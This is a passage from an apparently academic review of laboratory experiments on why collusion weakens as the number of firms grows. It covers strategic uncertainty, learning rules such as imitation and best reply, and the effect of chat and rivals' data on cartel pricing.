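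How much trust in each rival this requires depends on how a player thinks about the group. A player might assume that people in the same position behave alike, so either all the others cooperate or none do. Boczoń and colleagues call these beliefs perfectly correlated, and with such beliefs group size does not change the trust required. A player with independent beliefs assumes that each rival's choice is unrelated to the others', as in the example with probability 0.8. For a group of four and a cost of $9, the break-even belief about each rival is then the cube root of one third, or 0.69.

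The experiment chose group sizes and costs to set the two accounts against each other. An earlier version of the paper, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, gives the results for the last five of 20 games, when participants had had time to learn:

| Players | Cost of cooperating | Break-even belief, correlated | Break-even belief, independent | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in later rounds | Later rounds in which all the others cooperated |
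|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Under correlated beliefs, cooperation at a cost of $9 should be the same with two players as with four, but in round 1 it fell from 50% with two to 4% with four. The incentive explanation can't account for this very large effect of the number of players either, since the payoffs and the critical discount factor were the same in both groups.

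The assumption of independent beliefs fits the later rounds well. Pairs paying $9 and groups of four paying $1 have the same break-even belief, and they cooperated at nearly the same rate, 45% and 41%. The two groups with a break-even belief of 0.69 had less similar rates, 1% and 18%, although no one in either group ever saw all the others cooperate.

In round 1, however, people tried to cooperate far more often when trying cost little, even where the break-even beliefs were equal. With 36% of people cooperating, the chance that nine others all cooperate is about one in ten thousand, but an attempt in a group of ten needed a chance of at least one in 27 to break even. After 15 games of experience, about a third of the participants made an attempt that was almost certain to fail. This looks like the pattern that quantal response equilibrium assumes, in which people make mistakes more often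 when the mistakes cost less. The break-even belief therefore seems better at predicting whether a group will succeed than at describing how individuals decide.

Getting four out of four players to cooperate is harder than getting two out of two, whatever the players believe. To address this, Boczoń and colleagues added a version in which only two of the four players had to cooperate, and found that cooperation was still lower than in pairs. But in this version each player would prefer to be one of the two who defect while the other two cooperate, so the comparison with pairs doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

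### Changing the group, and letting it talk

If people hold back because they doubt others will cooperate, they should change their behaviour as soon as they hear that the group size has changed. In some sessions, the experimenters changed the size of the groups after ten games without warning, keeping the cost at $9. When groups of four became pairs, cooperation in round 1 rose from 18% to 60% in the next game and stayed there. Participants did not need to learn by experience that cooperating is safer with one rival than with three.

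The change in the other direction was slower. When pairs became groups of four, cooperation in round 1 first rose slightly, from 53% to 60%, and then fell to 17% over the following games. People apparently kept the confidence they had gained in pairs until their experience in groups of four lowered it. Both sets of participants ended up cooperating at roughly the same rate as people who had played only in the group size they switched to.

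Vespa and colleagues also let groups of four exchange free-form messages before each game, in the condition where cooperation had almost vanished. Cooperation rose from 4% to 99% in round 1 and from 1% to 81% in later rounds. The messages did not change the payoffs, so the incentive to cooperate must already have been strong enough. They then lowered the probability of another round to one half, at which cooperating is worthwhile only for a player who is certain that all the others will cooperate. With messages, 30% of players cooperated in round 1 and only 4% in later rounds.

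These results fit the idea that talk helps players cooperate by removing doubt about what others will do, and that it fails when they have no incentive to cooperate. But messages can also create promises that people feel bound to keep, or make strangers like each other, and the experiment doesn't separate those effects from a change in what players expect. Market experiments in which firms can talk further test how far the result applies to pricing.

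### The conflict with the normalised markets

Hanaki and Masiliūnas also held payoffs fixed as the number of firms grew, and found that average output relative to the Nash equilibrium was the same with two, three and four firms. Their experiment differs from the two prisoner's dilemma studies in several ways.

| | Hanaki and Masiliūnas | Martinez-Martinez and Normann | Boczoń and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
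| End of the game | Known, after 20 rounds | Random, after 60 seconds on average | Random, after four rounds on average |
| Choices | 17 outputs | Two, or a slider | Two |
| How rivals affect a player's payoff | Through their average output | Through the share who cooperate | Through whether all of them cooperate |
| Held fixed as groups grow | Single-round payoffs | Payoffs and critical discount factor | Payoffs and critical discount factor, or break-even belief |
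| Effect of more players | None on average output | Less cooperation, but only slightly less with a slider | Much less cooperation |

The known ending may matter most because, in theory, it rules out a collusive equilibrium. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's participants therefore did not face uncertainty about which of two equilibria the others would choose. The study's null result is weak evidence on whether strategic uncertainty matters in markets with no known end.

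The number of choices could also account for the conflict. Martinez-Martinez and Normann found a large group-size effect with two choices but, like Hanaki and Masiliūnas, could not detect one in the neutral game with a slider, which offered many choices. In both experiments, pairs cooperated little in the cases without a group-size effect. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's normalised pairs produced 98% of the Nash output, so there was almost no collusion for a third or fourth firm to reduce.

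Each player also has less power to punish a defector in a larger group, which complicates the case for strategic uncertainty. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2014) note in *Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas* that earlier work in evolutionary game theory attributed the difficulty of cooperating in large groups to the lack of individual control. That problem remains in Martinez-Martinez and Normann's design. In a neutral pair, a player who punishes a defector by defecting too cuts the defector's earnings from 18 to 10. In a group of nine, one player who does the same cuts them only from 18 to 17. Grim trigger does not capture this difference because it assumes that everyone punishes at once, which real groups may not do. Some of the fall in cooperation could therefore come from weak punishment, even though the critical discount factor is the same for every group size.

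In the game that Boczoń and colleagues used, a defector earns $11 if even one other player defects, whatever the size of the group. If everyone else cooperates, the defector earns $29 when cooperating costs $9 and $21 when it costs $1. Cooperation still collapsed when the group grew from two to four, so diluted punishment can't fully explain the effect of adding players. But their game is unusually harsh on attempts to cooperate, because a single defector ruins the round for everyone else. That resembles price competition with identical goods more than quantity competition. Strategic uncertainty should therefore matter more in price-setting markets, and the number effect is sharper there.

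An experiment that combined these designs could separate the two explanations. It would use Hanaki and Masiliūnas's normalised payoffs for two, three and four firms, end each game at random with a continuation probability of 0.9, and let participants play many games. The critical discount factor would be 0.61 for every market size, while the break-even belief would rise from 0.03 with two firms to 0.21 with three and 0.39 with four. All three sizes should collude equally often if incentives cause the number effect, but pairs should collude more often if doubt about rivals causes it, because a participant in a pair faces the payoffs of a four-firm market but needs to trust only one rival.

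The result would be easier to interpret if some markets allowed only the collusive and Nash outputs and others allowed the full range. This would test whether having many choices suppresses collusion in markets, as the slider did in the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters should also pay participants for accurate guesses about their rivals' first choices. Both prisoner's dilemma studies rely on beliefs inferred from payoffs and behaviour, so their results don't distinguish players who doubt the others from players who trust them but can't resist defecting.

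## Third explanation: how firms learn, by imitation or by best reply

The incentive and risk explanations both assume some foresight, because participants must weigh a gain now against losses later or guess whether their rivals will cooperate. Participants may instead react to the last round by a rule of thumb. That rule then determines how collusive or competitive the market becomes, even if nobody meant to collude or to compete.

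Most of the research concerns two learning rules. Under best-reply learning, a firm chooses the output that would have been most profitable against its rivals' last outputs. Under imitate-the-best, it copies the output of whichever firm earned most in the last round. In a Cournot market, best-reply learning tends to move output towards the Nash outcome, and imitate-the-best towards the competitive one.

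### Why best replies overshoot

Suppose four firms in the worked example sell 21.8 units each, 2 more than at the Nash outcome. Each firm's three rivals together sell 6 units more than at Nash, so its best reply is to sell 3 units less than its Nash quantity. If only one firm did this, total output would move closer to the Nash total. But when all four do it at once, total output goes from 8 units above the Nash total to 12 below it, and in the next round to 18 above.

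With *n* firms, simultaneous best replies multiply the gap between total output and the Nash total by −(n − 1)/2 each round. Starting 8 units above Nash, total output would be:

| Firms | Nash total | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 74 | 62 | 68 | 65 | 66.5 |
| 3 | 74.25 | 82.25 | 66.25 | 82.25 | 66.25 | 82.25 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 87.2 | 67.2 | 97.2 | 52.2 | 119.7 |

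Inertia, meaning that some firms keep their old output in any given round, restores stability because fewer firms correct the same error at once. If four firms start at 10 units each and take turns choosing their best replies, total output rises to 64.5, 76.8, 82.9 and 85.9 over the first four moves and is 80.6 after each firm has moved three times. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) prove in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* that best-reply learning with inertia always reaches the Nash outcome. When one firm moves to its best reply, it raises the product of the price-cost margin and all four outputs. This product has an upper limit and stops rising only at the Nash outcome, so a run of single moves ends there. In simulations where each firm had a one-in-three chance of keeping its old output, markets came within 1% of Nash after 26.5 rounds on average.

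The Berlin markets stayed stable even without inertia. Huck and colleagues found that only about 5% of participants' output changes in these markets went exactly to the best reply. Around half stopped well short of it, and a fifth went in the wrong direction. Many participants also moved towards their rivals' average output. With four firms, a mixture of best reply and copying the average is stable as long as best reply has less than 80% of the weight.

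### Why copying the top earner leads to competition

Now suppose that three of the four firms sell the Nash quantity of 19.8 and the fourth sells 24. The price falls from 20.8 to 16.6. The fourth firm earns 374 instead of 392, but the other three earn only 309, because they get the same lower price on fewer units. A firm that copies the top earner therefore raises its output to 24, even though doing so reduced the fourth firm's profit. If all three do this, total output is 96, the price is 4 and each firm earns 72.

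Every firm earns the same margin per unit, so when the price is above cost the largest producer earns most, and copying it raises output. When the price is below cost, the smallest producer loses least, and copying it lowers output. Copying stops changing output only at the competitive outcome, where each firm sells 24.75 units. If one firm then sells a unit less, it earns 23.75 while its rivals earn 24.75, and if it sells a unit more, it loses 25.75 while they lose 24.75, so nobody copies it in either case. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that a market of imitators who occasionally make mistakes spends almost all its time at the competitive outcome.

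His result holds for any number of firms, so two imitators reach the same price as four. That price means an *r* of 1.5 with two firms and 1.25 with four. Taken literally, the imitation rule therefore predicts the reverse of the number effect it is meant to explain.

Imitation could still raise output faster in larger markets. Suppose each participant's first output is equally likely to be anywhere from half to one and a half times the Nash quantity. The highest output then averages 1.17 times the Nash quantity in a pair and 1.30 times in a group of four. If everyone copies it, the larger group starts out more competitive, and in a short game this could be mistaken for an effect of the number of firms on collusion.

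Firms could follow other rules, which require different information and lead to different outcomes. Under trial and error, a firm keeps moving its output in the same direction if its last change raised its profit, and reverses direction if its profit fell. If all firms happen to cut output together, their profits all rise, so they keep cutting.

| Rule | What a firm must know | Where four firms end up |
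|---|---|---|
| Best reply, with inertia | Demand, cost and rivals' total output | Nash total, 79.2 |
| Imitate-the-best | Each rival's output and profit | Competitive total, 99 |
| Copy the average | Rivals' average output | Depends on where they start |
| Trial and error | Its own last two outputs and profits | About 57 in simulations, near the collusive 49.5 |

### Changing what participants can see

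Because the rules need different information, an experimenter can test them by controlling what participants know. Huck and colleagues did this with 120 participants in four-firm markets that lasted 40 rounds. There were six groups in each of five conditions, one of which was the Berlin markets with inertia. The table gives average total output over the last 20 rounds.

| Knowledge of demand and cost | Saw each rival's output and profit | Total output | *r* |
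|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | 82.6 | 1.04 |
| Complete | Yes | 91.6 | 1.16 |
| Partial | Yes | 96.4 | 1.22 |
| None | No | 93.6 | 1.18 |
| None | Yes | 138.9 | 1.75 |

Participants with partial knowledge knew that the price fell as total output rose, and that conditions were constant and the same for every firm.

Participants produced more when they could see rivals' profits, whether or not they knew the market, and less when they knew more about the market. With partial knowledge, total output did not differ significantly from the competitive level of 99, as Vega-Redondo's theory predicts. That comparison excludes one unusual group, in which one participant sold 99 or 100 units in 18 of the last 20 rounds and two others gave up and sold nothing.

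But imitation isn't the only thing that raised output. Participants who knew nothing about the market and saw only their own profit had nobody to imitate, yet they sold 93.6 units, so not understanding the market seems to be enough to push output well above Nash. Participants who could imitate but knew nothing else sold far more than 99 units and lost money in almost every round. Imitation should have corrected this, since the smallest producer was losing least, but participants lost only 1 per unit and received a fixed payment of 150 each round, so they had little reason to cut output quickly.

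Individual choices show a mixture of rules. Among the 24 participants who had complete knowledge and also saw their rivals' profits, 16 moved significantly towards the best reply and 6 towards the top earner's output, but hardly anyone followed either rule exactly. Trial and error predicted the direction of about 80% of decisions, counting an unchanged output as a correct prediction. When everyone follows that rule, the outcome is close to collusion, but no group came near collusion, and the price was above the collusive level of 50.5 in only 12 of 1,200 market rounds. Huck and colleagues point out that a single participant who departs from trial and error can change the outcome completely, which makes the rule less likely to produce collusion in a larger group.

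### Rivals' data in price-setting markets

Economists had mostly expected information about rivals to help collusion. George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels break down because members can cut prices secretly, so firms that see each other's choices should collude more easily. In *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) tested this in four-firm markets with differentiated goods. All 96 participants knew demand and cost and saw the average choice of their rivals. Half also saw each rival's choice and profit.

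When firms chose quantities, the Nash output was 74.5 per firm and the imitation prediction was 89.4. Participants averaged 74.7 without individual data and 83.4 with it, and every group that had the data sold more than every group that didn't. When firms chose prices, the Nash price was 39.25 and the imitation prediction was 31.8. Prices averaged 45.2 without individual data and 41.3 with it, which is again closer to the imitation prediction, but the difference was not significant.

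Huck and colleagues suggest that copying a low price obviously cuts the profit on each unit, while the harm from copying a high output is harder to see. There was also a smaller effect to find in the price-setting market, where imitation lowers the predicted price by only about 7 from the Nash price, compared with about 45 in the quantity-setting market. Imitation does not always lead quickly to low prices, and it helped to hold Abbink and Brandts's markets at 24 for long stretches.

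A case from outside the laboratory supports Stigler. Denmark's competition authority began publishing concrete firms' transaction prices in October 1993, and prices in the industry then rose by 15–20%. Both findings can be right, because groups of four in the laboratory hardly ever collude, so there is little collusion for better monitoring to protect and the information is useful mainly for copying. Concrete producers who already wanted to keep prices up could have used the published prices to catch a price cutter.

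### Whom to copy

Three-firm markets seem to respond differently to the same information. Bigoni and Fort (2013), in *Information and Learning in Oligopoly*, summarise an experiment by Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), who varied what participants in groups of three knew about one another. Markets tended to reach the competitive outcome only if participants saw their rivals' profits. The collusive outcome was a stable resting point only if participants saw what each rival produced. If they saw neither, the Nash outcome was the only one. Huck and colleagues report that in the 1997 version of the study, output was never above the Nash level, and information about profits raised it, but not significantly.

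Offerman and colleagues explain the collusive markets by a different kind of imitation, in which firms follow the "exemplary firm", the one whose output would be best for the industry if all firms chose it. A market in which everyone does this ends up at the collusive outcome. Suppose three firms in the worked example sell 16.5, 20 and 28 units. The firm selling 28 earns the most, 966 against 569 for the firm selling 16.5. But each firm would earn only 420 if all three sold 28, and 817 if all three sold 16.5, so the firm selling 16.5 is the exemplary one. Following it requires more understanding than copying the top earner, because a participant has to work out what would happen if everyone did the same.

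The outcome also depends on whether a firm copies its direct rivals or firms in other markets, a case that Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) added to the theory. Suppose a firm's three rivals each sell the Nash quantity of 19.8 units, 59.4 in total, and the firm watches firms in other markets whose rivals do the same. If one of those firms sells 19.8 units and earns 392 while another sells 24 and earns 374, the best one to copy is the firm at the Nash quantity. Within a single market, the same rule leads firms to raise output, because it compares the firm that expanded with the rivals whose price fell as a result. Other details of the rule matter less. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2012) reports that, in the 2007 theory, the competitive outcome also results if firms copy a more successful rival with a probability that grows with its lead.

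### What participants look at

In all of these experiments the experimenter decided what participants saw, so we can't tell from them what participants would have looked for. Bigoni and Fort hid the information behind boxes on the screen. Participants could open one box at a time by moving the mouse over it, and the software recorded which boxes they opened and for how long. Each market had four firms and lasted 40 rounds, with a limit of 30 seconds per round and the same demand and cost as Hanaki and Masiliūnas's standard four-firm markets.

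Best replies to rivals' past outputs were the main influence on choices. Participants who looked at individual rivals' outputs also tended to imitate the most successful rival, which made their markets more competitive. A participant's own past profits from each output influenced choices at least as much as imitation did. Learning from one's own payoffs is called reinforcement learning, and many pricing algorithms use a version of it.

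Participants chose what to look at, so looking may have led them to copy, or an inclination to copy may have led them to look. Someone who wants to beat the others has a reason to check how they are doing. The Berlin experiments are better evidence that information about others causes imitation, because the experimenters decided who saw it.

Two other experiments in Bigoni and Fort's survey found little imitation. Rassenti and colleagues (2000) ran five-firm markets in which the least efficient firm's cost was up to nine times that of the most efficient, and neither best reply nor imitation fitted the results. This is a poor test of imitation, because a high-cost firm gains nothing by copying a low-cost firm's output. When Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003) made the market harder to understand for pairs and trios, output rose but stayed far from the competitive level, and pairs imitated successful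 rivals less. Only the trios showed a weak trend towards competition. If pairs are generally less inclined to imitate, that would help explain the number effect, but one weak trend is little evidence for it.

### What changes over 1,200 rounds

Most of these games lasted 40 to 60 rounds. Friedman and colleagues ran games of 1,200 rounds by making each round four seconds long and keeping each participant's output unchanged until they clicked on a new one. Their 72 participants, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played in pairs or trios and got new rivals after rounds 400 and 800. They knew almost nothing about demand or cost but saw every firm's output and profit after each round, the conditions that had produced the most imitation.

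In this market, firms' total revenue was 120 whatever they sold and each unit cost 10, so they jointly earned the most by selling as little as the rules allowed. They could collude by moving the slider all the way to one end, which may have made collusion easier to find. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, a comment with the same main title as the original paper, removed this feature by using the market from the worked example. They ran it with two and with four firms and kept participants in the same groups throughout.

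Converting the average outputs of both experiments to the collusion index, measured from Nash, gives:

| Experiment | Firms | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 1–400 | Rounds 401–800 | Rounds 801–1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 2 | −0.42 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Friedman and colleagues | 3 | −0.16 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Oechssler and colleagues | 2 | −0.51 | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
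| Oechssler and colleagues | 4 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −0.40 | −0.33 |

Output fell in every kind of market, but by very different amounts. The two sets of pairs ended with similar scores despite their different demand curves, so the slider's end position is less likely to explain the collusion in the original experiment.

The averages combine markets that behaved quite differently. In Friedman and colleagues' last 400 rounds, the median output of participants in pairs corresponds to an index of 0.94, so most pairs colluded almost fully and a minority pulled the average down. Three of Oechssler and colleagues' six pairs reached the collusive output and held it, and the other three settled near Nash. Of the six four-firm markets, three stayed near the competitive output and never reached Nash. The other three fell to about the Nash total at least some of the time, and one of them approached collusion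 around round 800 before moving away again.

If market size made no difference, all three collusive markets would be two-firm markets about 9% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that size matters. The averages are stronger evidence. Output in the four-firm markets had stopped falling by about round 600, so another few hundred rounds would probably not have produced collusion.

### How pairs escape imitation

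Friedman and colleagues estimated how participants changed their output from one round to the next. In the first 50 rounds, members of a pair closed about 59% of the gap to the larger producer, who had usually earned more, and otherwise barely reacted to the rival's output. In the last 50 rounds, they closed about 32% of the gap to the rival's output whether it was higher or lower, and the additional adjustment toward the larger producer was no longer statistically significant. Trios made the same switch from copying the largest producer to matching the average of their rivals.

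Matching a rival's output supports collusion. In the worked example, both firms sell 33 units and earn 1,089. If one cuts its output to 28, it earns 1,064 in that round while its rival earns 1,254. Under imitate-the-best, the firm that made the cut would go back to 33. If the rival matches the cut instead, each earns 1,204 from then on. If a firm later raises its output, its rival punishes it by doing the same in the next round, but cuts back once the firm does. Trial and error also helps, since both firms see their profits rise as they cut together.

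The participants managed this without understanding the market very well. At the end of some sessions, Friedman and colleagues paid them for choosing the more profitable of two outputs against given rivals. All 12 participants who had played in pairs knew that cheating on a collusive rival is profitable, but none knew that selling more than the Nash quantity is a mistake when the rival sells the Nash quantity. They could hardly have threatened to return to a Nash outcome they couldn't identify, so grim trigger doesn't realistically describe what sustained their collusion.

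Matching worked less well with three firms. In the last 400 rounds, a spell of collusion lasted 174 rounds on average in pairs and 67 in trios. After a breakdown, pairs needed 14 rounds to return to collusion and trios needed 90. In the first 400 rounds, pairs had needed 68 and trios 86, so only pairs had become quicker.

### Whether learning competes with the other explanations

Imitation can explain why output exceeds the Nash level in larger markets, which the incentive and risk explanations cannot. Output rises further above Nash when participants can see who earns the most. Error also contributes, and was enough on its own to reproduce the overproduction in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's four-firm markets.

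Imitation can't explain why two firms collude. It predicts a competitive outcome for pairs too, and the pairs in the 1,200-round games began to collude only when they stopped imitating. A learning explanation of the number effect has to show why pairs abandon imitation sooner than larger groups and replace it with a better rule, which Vega-Redondo's theory doesn't explain.

Some evidence favours learning over foresight. If firms respond only to past rounds, the discount factor should not affect their choices, and Feinberg and colleagues found that higher discount rates did not reduce collusion. When Boczoń and colleagues combined pairs into groups of four, subjects kept cooperating at first and stopped only after several bad games, as they would if they were learning from results.

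Other evidence goes against learning rules based only on past results. In Boczoń and colleagues' experiment, participants who moved from groups of four to pairs cooperated far more in their first game as pairs, before they had any results from pairs to learn from. In Friedman and colleagues' markets, collusion tended to collapse in the last few rounds before a change of rivals, which makes sense only if participants were thinking ahead.

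Learning is, most plausibly, mainly how the other two explanations operate. Participants don't calculate a critical discount factor, but over many rounds they learn the incentive to collude by finding that a rival responds to an increase in output and that a cut brings higher profits if the rival follows. The break-even belief measures doubt about whether the rival will follow, and a participant in a pair can resolve that doubt by cutting output once and waiting a few rounds. In a trio, this test is harder to run and interpret because one rival may follow while the other expands. Punishment is also less precise, because a firm that raises its output in response to a cheater lowers the price for the rival who kept to the agreed level as well. If that rival is matching too, it raises its own output in return.

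## Whether talk or targeted punishment restores collusion in larger markets

Most of the experiments described so far keep participants silent and let them punish a cheat only by lowering the price for everyone. Both restrictions should hinder collusion more in larger groups, where rivals' intentions are harder to read and a price cut also punishes firms that did not cheat. If groups of four or six colluded as well as pairs without these restrictions, the difference between small and large groups would be due more to the laboratory rules than to the number of firms.

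### One minute of chat in every round

Fonseca and Normann tested the effect of talk with 168 students at the University of Exeter. Each market had two, four, six or eight firms with no costs and 300 simulated buyers, each willing to pay up to 100 for one unit. In every round, each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. As in the bidding game, the firm with the lowest price sold to every buyer, and firms that tied for lowest shared the buyers, so competition should push the price to 0 or 1.

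In the main sessions, each group first played 29 rounds in silence. It then played 24 more, and before each of these its members could type messages to one another for one minute. Nobody knew in advance about the chat. There were six markets of each size. The table gives the average selling price, which is the lowest price in the market, excluding the first five rounds.

| Firms | Price without talk | Price with talk | Gain from talk | Gain, counting only the last five rounds of talk |
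|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 | 40.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 57.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 56.1 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 37.6 |

Prices were higher with talk than without it in all 24 markets, and eight firms that could talk charged slightly more than two that couldn't. Even with talk, though, the price was 38 points lower with eight firms than with two. The price fell gradually as the number of firms rose, and markets of the same size differed a lot, so only the difference between two and eight firms is significant.

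In the silent groups, the average posted price rose from 18 with four firms to 29 with eight, because more participants in the larger groups posted high prices to signal that they were willing to collude. The selling price still fell, because one low price was enough to set it.

Talk raises prices most in markets with four firms. From two firms to four, the price without talk falls by 44 points and the price with talk by only 12, so the gain from talk grows. Beyond four firms, the price without talk is already close to zero and can fall only another 5 points, while the price with talk falls by 26. Pairs gain little from talking because they do quite well without it, and groups of eight gain less than groups of four because their agreements often fail.

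Medium-sized groups appear to gain most, but the data are too uncertain to place the peak at exactly four firms. The gain is larger with four firms than with two at a p-value of 0.055, and the gains with six and eight firms do not differ significantly from the gain with two. In the last five rounds, groups of four and six firms gained about the same.

This matters for predicting cartels because a firm deciding whether to risk an illegal agreement should compare its profit with and without talking. Fonseca and Normann illustrate this with an expected fine equivalent to 50 points of price, which would leave talk profitable in more of their four-firm markets than in markets of any other size. Davies and Olczak (2008) found a similar contrast outside the laboratory. The European Commission's merger decisions treat tacit collusion as a danger only in fairly symmetric duopolies, but the prosecuted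 cartels in Davies and Olczak's sample had six members on average.

### After the chat closed

Fonseca and Normann also ran six four-firm markets in the opposite order, with talk first. Prices averaged 89.0 while the firms could talk and 67.0 after the chat closed, compared with 6.0 in the four-firm markets that had not yet talked. In one market, the price was higher after the chat closed than before. Practice can't explain the gap between 67.0 and 6.0, because in another six four-firm markets that played both phases without talk, prices averaged 2.8 in the first phase and 5.7 in the second.

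The difference between 67.0 and 6.0 is large, but its p-value is 0.055 because prices held up much better in some markets than in others. Prices also drifted down during the silent phase, so a longer one might have ended well below 67. Even so, the result shows that four price-setting firms can keep prices far above cost without talking if they have once agreed on what to do. The payoffs of a four-firm market therefore don't rule out silent collusion. The groups that started in silence lacked a way to begin colluding.

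Fonseca and Normann call the collusion in these silent rounds tacit because the firms could no longer talk. Under Green and colleagues' definition it would count as explicit, since the firms set it up by talking. Either way, it would distort cartel fines, as Fonseca and Normann point out. Courts may estimate the damage by comparing prices before and after a cartel ends, and the estimate will be too low if prices stay high out of habit.

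### How agreements broke

When participants could talk, they usually proposed a price of 100 immediately. Some occasionally suggested a lower common price, but groups soon dropped these suggestions in favor of 100. The next table shows what happened to these agreements.

| Firms | Share of rounds at 100 | Average length of an agreement at 100 | Chance of staying at 100 in the next round | Chance of returning to 100 in the next round from a price below 99 |
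|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 10.8 rounds | 92% | 19% |
| 4 | 75% | 16.0 rounds | 95% | 9% |
| 6 | 24% | 4.3 rounds | 85% | 4% |
| 8 | 12% | 3.6 rounds | 78% | 1% |

Four-firm markets spent more rounds at a price of 100 than pairs did and kept their agreements longer. Their average price was still lower because their prices were very low whenever an agreement failed. The price was 0 or 1 in 11% of their rounds, and it was never that low in pairs.

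Talk was much better at starting collusion than at restoring it. As the last column shows, a pair that had fallen below 99 had about a one-in-five chance of being back at 100 in the next round. For a group of eight, the chance was about one in a hundred, even though its members could still talk for a minute before every round.

In one eight-firm market, for example, every firm charged 100 for twelve rounds, and then firm A charged 99 and took every buyer. Another member threatened a price war, A apologised, and the group agreed to go back to 100. In the next round A charged 99 again and B charged 98. The group argued, one member warned against punishing anyone because everybody would lose, and they agreed on 100 once more. Firm C then undercut the others, followed by A and H. Two firms finally charged zero for a round, although others pleaded with them not to. Prices over the remaining seven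 rounds averaged 38.4, and the group never got back to 100.

It is hard to say whether an earlier punishment would have saved this cartel. Fonseca and Normann suspect that the disagreement over punishing and the empty threats encouraged more members to cheat. Across all market sizes, they counted 19 cases in which a group pricing at 100 was clearly undercut at 99. In 8 of them, the price was still 99 or higher in the next round, so forgiveness was common. It was most common in groups of eight, whose agreements were also the shortest, but this is only a hint because there were so few cases.

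A few groups avoided the problem by taking turns. One firm charged 99 and served the whole market while the rest charged 100, and the next firm did the same in the following round. These groups took turns for 64 rounds in total without any undercutting, even though in theory turn-taking requires slightly more patience than a common price. Everyone knew whose turn it was, so nobody could mistake cheating for a misunderstanding.

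### Talk in quantity-setting markets

In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018), 180 students in Düsseldorf played the Cournot market of the worked example for 24 rounds, with two, four or six firms. Firms in half the markets chatted before every round and the rest never did, so no group carried habits from silent play into the chat. There were nine two-firm, nine four-firm and six six-firm markets with chat, and the same numbers without it.

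The table converts their average outputs to the collusion index, measured from Nash.

| Firms | Total output without talk | Total output with talk | Index without talk | Index with talk | Joint profit gained per round by talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7 | 49.7 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 168 |
| 4 | 76.9 | 48.0 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 841 |
| 6 | 89.6 | 54.1 | −0.14 | 0.87 | 1,308 |

When participants couldn't talk, markets with more firms colluded less, as usual. When they could talk, this effect nearly disappeared, and total output at all three market sizes was close to the collusive total of 49.5. Groups of four sold slightly less than that. A weak effect may remain, because only three of the 24 markets with talk sold over 10% more than the collusive quantity, and all three had six firms. But Fonseca and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between the number of firms and output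 once participants could talk.

The gain from talk therefore keeps growing with the number of firms here and does not peak at four. It grows mostly because Nash profits fall as firms are added, which lowers what silent firms earn, while firms that talk earn nearly the full collusive profit at any market size. If silent firms played Nash exactly and talking firms colluded perfectly, the gains would be 272, 882 and 1,250.

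Fonseca and colleagues suggest that talk held up better in the Cournot markets than in the price-setting markets because a firm loses less when a rival cheats. A price of 100 is easier to find than the best joint output, but a single undercut leaves every other price-setting firm with nothing. In the worked example with six Cournot firms, a loyal firm's profit falls from 408 to 238 when one rival cheats as profitably as it can, so the other firms have less reason to stop colluding.

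The critical discount factor may be another reason. In both experiments, play continued with probability 5/6 after each round from the twentieth on, which gives a discount factor of 0.83. Six quantity-setting firms need only 0.67 to sustain collusion. Six price-setting firms need 0.83, exactly what the experiments provided, and eight need 0.875. With talk, collusion was close to complete where the discount factor was well above the requirement, and much less consistent in the price-setting markets of six and eight firms. Talk may therefore remove most of the doubt about rivals, so that the remaining effect of the number of firms reflects incentives. This is consistent with the experiment by Vespa and colleagues, where messages produced lasting cooperation only when the game was likely enough to continue.

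On this reading, eight price-setting firms should not have been able to hold a high price, yet they averaged 55. A larger group is also more likely to include one greedy or impatient person, who alone can ruin collusion in a price-setting market. That would produce the same pattern even if no one responded to the discount factor.

Talk does not always make larger groups collude as much as smaller ones in quantity-setting markets either. Waichman and others (2014) tested students and managers, and found more collusion with two firms than with three even when participants could communicate. They also compared free chat with a menu of ready-made messages. The managers behaved much the same with both. The students chose outputs similar to the managers' with free chat, but produced more than the managers with ready-made messages. Most other experiments use only students, so they may understate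 how well experienced people can collude with limited means of communication.

### Promises against records

Cartel members use their conversations to make promises about the future and report on the past. Stigler's theory implies that the reports should matter, because firms can't punish secret price cuts. Firms can break promises without penalty, so in theory promises may have no effect.

In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thöni separately tested the effects of chat and of seeing each rival's sales, with 300 students in Hamburg. Groups of three firms sold in three identical markets for 20 rounds, and each market was the "home" of one firm. In every market the collusive price was 38 and the Nash price was 20. Some groups could chat once, for three minutes, after round 10. Among both the groups that could chat and those that could not, some saw how much each rival sold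 in each market after every round, while the others saw only their rivals' combined sales.

Over the last ten rounds, the average price was 21.8 with neither chat nor individual records, 23.7 with records alone, 33.8 with chat alone, and 34.1 with both. The effect of records alone was not significant in this experiment and was still borderline (p = 0.059) when Freitag and colleagues added data from a version with four markets. Once a group had talked, individual records made no detectable difference.

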